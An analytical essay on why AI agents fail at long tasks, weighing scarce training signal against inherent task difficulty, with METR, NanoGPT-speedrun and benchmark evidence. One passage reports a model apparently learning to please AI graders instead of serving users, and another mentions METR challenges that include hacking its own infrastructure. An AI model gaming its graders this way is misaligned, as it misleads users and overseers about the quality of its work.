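Agents can port half a million lines of code, but they have sold tungsten cubes at a loss and abandoned their most ambitious research aims within a day. This unevenness has two main explanations. The signal account is that agents do badly where companies have no cheap way to score their attempts, because models have had little useful practice at such work. The difficulty account is that long work requires learning on the job, unstated knowledge and good judgment, which more practice tasks won't supply. These explanations lead to different forecasts because companies can pay for practice tasks but may have to invent a way for models to learn on the job.

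### One score for thousands of actions

The argument that the training signal is missing starts from the fact that reinforcement learning needs a score for each practice attempt. A computer can check a mathematical answer or run a program's tests in seconds. An expert may need an hour to judge a business plan, and it may take years to find out whether the business survives.

*AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) describes large gains from reasoning models where answers are easy to verify. Between January and October 2025, the best score rose from about 10% to 25% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and from about 5% to 25% on Humanity's Last Exam, which has expert questions from over 100 fields. But as Naam points out, benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program has to judge success. Benchmark scores alone therefore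 can't show whether models improved less on tasks that are harder to score.

Length makes a score less informative. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information, as much as the toss of a fair coin. If the agent succeeds with probability *p*, the result carries on average

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits. This is one bit when success and failure are equally likely, whether the run took ten steps or ten thousand. The model therefore gets at most a tenth of a bit per step from the short run and a ten-thousandth of a bit per step from the long one. In practice it gets even less from long tasks, because it fails most of them. If one run in 100 succeeds, the average result carries 0.08 bits, and if one in 1,000 succeeds, it carries 0.01 bits.

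The result also doesn't show which action caused it. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Identifying one fatal step takes 3.3 bits of information in a run of ten steps and 13.3 bits in a run of ten thousand, and a single pass-or-fail result provides at most one. The simplest training methods make every action in a successful run slightly more likely and every action in a failed run slightly less likely. If the Chicago agent makes five good choices and then fails by paying too much for the hotel, these methods discourage all six choices.

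It takes many runs to tell good actions from bad ones. Suppose a task has ten decisions, and getting a particular one right raises the chance of success from 45% to 55%. Trainers would need about 200 runs with each choice to distinguish that difference from chance (at two standard errors). If the task had a hundred decisions and each mattered a tenth as much, they would need about 20,000 runs with each choice. Each run would also be ten times as long, so the computation would grow about a thousandfold. Real training needs less computation than this because a model can learn a general habit, such as rereading the instructions, that improves many decisions at once.

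Toby Ord's September 2025 essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* makes a related comparison. In pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, it gets a correction after every token, but in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens before it gets a single score. Ord estimated that this change cut the information available to a model per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. His estimate counts bits without weighing their value, and one bit that confirms a proof may be worth more than thousands that show which synonym an author preferred.

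Companies can't easily make up the shortfall with examples, because few complete records of long work exist. Programmers publish the finished program, but rarely the false starts, discarded plans and conversations that changed the requirements. A model can be trained on millions of scientific papers without any record of how the researchers spent the six months before writing them.

Software tasks avoid much of this problem. A program with 500 tests gives up to 500 results per attempt, and a failed test often points to the fault. Companies can also hire vendors such as Scale, Mercor and Surge to supply more practice tasks, according to *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of METR's time-horizon chart. Much office work would need human graders instead. If an expert takes five hours to review a week-long project and charges $100 an hour, scoring 10,000 attempts would cost $5 million.

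If agents are unreliable because the training signal is missing, they should do well on long tasks that can be scored easily and exactly, do badly on short tasks that can't, and improve quickly wherever companies can build practice tasks.

### What practice may not teach

Dwarkesh Patel argued for the difficulty explanation in his June 2025 essay *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner*. He wrote that people become valuable at work mainly because they pick up context and learn from their own small failures, which language models don't do in any lasting way after training. He compared working with a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away at the first mistake and giving the next pupil written notes on what went wrong, which would teach nobody to play, however good the notes were.

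Notes for an agent have the same weakness. Suppose a company's monthly sales report has to leave out one customer's returns because of an old dispute that everyone in the office remembers but nobody wrote down. A new employee gets this wrong once, and while finding out why, she learns whom to ask about other exceptions. An agent can record that rule in its notes, but it starts next month's report with the same habits that led to the mistake.

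Real work also contains difficulties that test designers tend to leave out. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* repeats METR's own observations that its tasks involve no other agents to work with or compete against, and that few of them involve scarce resources or punish mistakes. An AI purchasing agent faces all three difficulties. If it bargains badly with a supplier, it may lose the deal and the supplier's goodwill, and it may never find out what a better offer would have achieved.

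The remaining premise is about how much work reliability takes. Andrej Karpathy, who formerly led self-driving at Tesla, told Patel in October 2025 that each further "nine" takes about as much work as the last. Going from 99% to 99.9% takes about as much work as going from 90% to 99%, though the gain in percentage points is a tenth as large. He recalled that his team got through two or three nines in about five years at Tesla.

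This premise is compatible with METR's exponential trend, even though it sounds pessimistic. Each extra nine of per-step reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, lets an agent complete about ten times as many steps with a 50% chance of success. An agent that gained one nine a year would therefore lengthen its horizon tenfold a year. *METR Time Horizons* (2026), a forum post, puts recent growth at about that rate. Users who need high reliability still have to wait. An agent that gets 99% of steps right and gains a nine a year needs two more years before it can finish a hundred-step task 99 times in 100.

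If agents fail because the work is too hard, they will keep failing at tasks that need a new idea or unwritten knowledge, even where they can measure their results exactly. In that case, more practice tasks will mostly help with similar tasks.

### A mathematical limit

Varin Sikka and Vishal Sikka argue in *Hallucination Stations* (2025) that some tasks are beyond any agent built on a language model, however much it is trained. The amount of computation a model does for each token depends on its size and on the length of the text before it. If a task requires more computation than that, the model can't do it correctly except by luck.

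Finding the shortest round trip through 20 cities is an example. There are about 61 quadrillion possible routes, so a model that simply writes down an answer can't have compared them all. Asking a second model to check the answer doesn't help, because confirming that no shorter route exists can take as much computation as finding the shortest one.

The limit applies to a model working alone. An agent can write out intermediate steps, which gives it more computation, although the Sikkas argue that this still falls far short for the hardest problems. It can also run a conventional program, such as one that finds the best route through 20 cities in seconds without comparing every route. A proof checker will reject a wrong proof however the model produced it. Vishal Sikka himself has accepted that components built around a model can overcome its limits.

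The argument also doesn't explain most of the failures on record. Agents failed to choose from a drop-down menu, notice a key card on the floor, or remember that a drink is free in the next fridge, and these tasks take very little computation. But the reply about external checks only works if someone can write the check. That is possible for routes and proofs, but it is much harder to write a check for whether a research idea deserves a year of work.

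### Long tasks with answers and short ones without

A task's length alone doesn't make agents fail. MirrorCode, a benchmark by Epoch AI and METR, requires an agent to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), agents can complete MirrorCode tasks that would take people weeks. METR also found them significantly weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and modelling adversaries. Its evidence included eight open-ended challenges, ranging from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight.

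Both accounts can explain this contrast. MirrorCode's specification is precise and checkable, so a good copy is easy to tell from a bad one. But the task also avoids most of what Patel considers hard, because the agent doesn't have to get to know an office or interpret a customer's unclear wishes.

METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, tested judgment more directly. In one task, which Newsroom America describes, models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. This is hard because a good evaluation has to measure something important, be neither trivial nor impossible, and leave little room for cheating. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

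Yet newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. They had still produced nothing METR needed. The most likely explanation is that the bar is a minimum standard of quality, which a design can meet without being one that METR wants to use. On that reading, it would be wrong to call the designs "borderline useful".

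Finding no useful designs may also be weaker evidence than it sounds. A model that produces a useful design one time in ten has a 12% chance of producing none in 20 attempts.

The philosophy task supports the missing-signal explanation. A person can judge a short argument in minutes, so compounding errors and full context windows are unlikely to explain why models did worse than people. The task lacks a quick and undisputed way to tell whether a judgment is right, which would make the skill hard to train.

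The progress in designing evaluations is harder to explain with a simple version of the signal account, since no program can score such designs. Models may have applied skills learned from mathematics and code, or companies may have found other ways to score open-ended work, such as using AI models as graders. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish, so it may take years to tell how fast this kind of judgment is improving.

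AI graders are much cheaper than human experts, but a model can learn to earn high ratings from them instead of doing what the user wants. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi writes that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but is bad at working out what the user wanted. He also thinks it is very good at doing what an AI grader will rate highly. These are one commentator's impressions, though he reports that most feedback from others was negative too. If OpenAI did rely on such graders, the model had plenty of training signal, but some of it rewarded the wrong behaviour.

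### Exact scores without success

OpenAI's own success rates fit poorly with the idea that the training signal is missing. Its agents succeeded only 25% of the time at writing code for running finished models, even though automated tests can check such code's output and speed. They succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, which no program can score reliably.

The signal account could still be right. Tests may miss faults that appear only under heavy use, and OpenAI's private code may look very different from anything the models practised on. The standard for success may also be lower for a message to a colleague than for code that thousands of people will depend on. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing how much practice the models had at each kind of work, but OpenAI's figures measure only how often they succeeded.

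The NanoGPT speedrun is a cleaner test because its score is exact. Volunteers compete to train a small language model fastest on standard hardware, and between May 2024 and spring 2026 they cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes over 82 records. METR had six AI models continue from the 78th record, with up to $10,000 to spend per run. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster, and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%.

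METR estimates that volunteers need about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500, for each 1% improvement. At that rate, $10,000 of their work would yield about a 4% improvement. METR considers the cost estimate very uncertain, but having an exact score clearly did not make the agents good at this work. The project's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable in principle, but many weren't very original. Contributors said they had spent most of their time on ideas that failed, so the work is hard for people too.

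A supporter of the signal account could reply that the score is exact, but confirming a small improvement takes many training runs. When training takes under two minutes, a 1% gain saves only about a second, which could easily be chance in a single run. The agents also had to find improvements that a community of volunteers had missed. Even so, this is some of the better evidence for the difficulty account, because the agents mostly lacked new ideas.

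*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* looked for such patterns across METR's own tasks. The author had GPT-5.4 inspect each task and answer about 25 mostly yes-or-no questions, such as whether an agent could check its score with little effort, whether the task resembled common training tasks and whether it needed new ideas. The author then compared the answers with four models' success rates. If METR's curve predicted 50% success on a two-hour task and the models averaged 70%, the task counted as unusually easy for AI.

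Hardly any of the factors made a clear difference. The three the author had considered most promising had small effects, one of them in the wrong direction. The only significant result was for tasks that agents could solve with known approaches, and it was barely significant on one of the three measures.

This null result isn't strong evidence against either account. All the tasks were software tasks that a program could score, so the author compared tasks with good signals to tasks with slightly better ones. The questions about scoring also concerned whether an agent could check its result while working, not whether a company could score attempts during training. The author still suspects that agents do best on tasks close to their training data and on tasks where they can improve a result in small, measurable steps.

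### Practising for the chart

If practice with a score improves models, companies could raise their models' time horizons by training them on the kinds of task METR uses. *How to game the METR plot* argues that this would be easy. In METR's original suite, only 14 tasks took a person between one and four hours, the range in which the best models' horizons fell for much of 2025. Solving one more would raise a model's success rate in that range by seven percentage points. Descriptions of the tasks were public, and most in this range were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning problems.

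Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at about 60% of tasks of one to two hours but at none of the six that took two to four hours. One commentator suspects that this was because most of the six were cybersecurity contests and Anthropic had been careful about training models in hacking. If so, the model's time horizon of about an hour partly reflected what Anthropic had chosen not to teach it.

Solving slightly more tasks can also make an agent's horizon much longer. One commenter noted that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 75% on METR's tasks overall and GPT-5 scored 70%, yet Opus 4.5's horizon was about twice as long.

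The post argues that companies invest in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity for their own reasons, not to improve their results on the chart, and that METR happens to test the same subjects. The chart would then represent progress in those subjects fairly but be misleading about progress in other work. The author also suspected that METR's choice of curve produced the exponential trend, but a METR employee showed that a different curve gave one too. The author accepted this but still considered the choice of subjects the bigger risk.

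A broader version of the argument is that time horizons mostly track the amount of relevant training data. Suppose every long task draws its parts from a large pool that includes a small share the agent has never learned to do. If more training halves that share, the agent can complete tasks with about twice as many parts at a 50% success rate, just as if its error rate per step had halved. On this view, longer tasks are harder mainly because they are more likely to contain something the agent has never practised.

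This would explain why a model that attempts one of METR's tasks repeatedly usually succeeds every time or fails every time. Random mistakes would produce a mix of successes and failures, but an agent that lacks a necessary skill will always fail. It would also help explain why Claude Fable 5 was so much slower in a Pokémon game it had never read about.

But data, computing power and research staff all grew quickly in the same years, so a horizon that tracks one will also appear to track the others. GPT-6 Astra's large gains on ARC-AGI-3, whose games are new to the models, suggest that not all progress comes from practice at similar tasks.

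The data view can still produce a testable forecast. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of companies' computing budgets. A company can raise that share from 1% to 10% and then to nearly 100%, but after that it can expand this training only as fast as it buys computers. The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026. The latest press figure is a doubling every 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year.

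### One problem or two?

The two accounts overlap, because scarce feedback can itself make work hard. Karpathy, whose argument about nines belongs to the difficulty account, also told Patel that learning from a final score is like sucking supervision through a straw. Patel points out in his essay that companies can't score a two-hour task until an agent has worked through all of it. Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in the analysis of METR's tasks, combines the two accounts when he says agents do best on software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify and don't need much novel thinking.

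People also have to manage with little feedback. A scientist may finish 30 projects in her career. If she learned only whether each one succeeded, she would get at most 30 bits of information. Many scientists still become good at choosing research questions because they learn more than one bit from each project. They can read a reviewer's objections, remember an early warning they ignored, and apply the lesson to a different subject.

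The training signal is therefore scarce only relative to how much a learner needs. Current training methods need many scored attempts, so they work poorly when each attempt takes a month. A model that learned from a failed project as efficiently as a scientist does would need far fewer attempts. It would also have much of the ability to learn on the job that Patel finds missing.

Until such a model exists, the two accounts predict different results in some experiments.

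| Experiment | If the signal is the main obstacle | If the work itself is the main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Train a model on thousands of evaluation designs scored by experts, then have other experts judge its new designs | Experts find many of the new designs useful | The designs suit the original scorers' tastes but are rarely useful |
| Give a model extensive practice at many kinds of speedrun, then test it on a new one | It finds improvements about as cheaply as people do | It mostly refines known techniques |
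| Follow progress in fields where nobody builds practice tasks | Agents improve slowly there | Agents improve about as fast as they do at equally hard work elsewhere |
| Keep an agent in one job for three months without retraining it | An agent with enough practice at similar jobs needs few corrections from the start | It keeps needing corrections, while a new employee needs fewer each month |

Companies could run the first two experiments now, although a poor result might only mean that they used too few examples. Outsiders would struggle to run either experiment or to follow the neglected fields, because companies rarely disclose which tasks they train their models on.

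An employer could run the three-month comparison with any public model. It would have to give the agent and a new employee similar work, let both keep notes, and count the corrections each needed every week. The agent might improve because its notes got better, so the employer should also start a fresh agent with a copy of those notes in the third month. If the fresh agent did just as well, everything useful the first one had learned would be in the notes.
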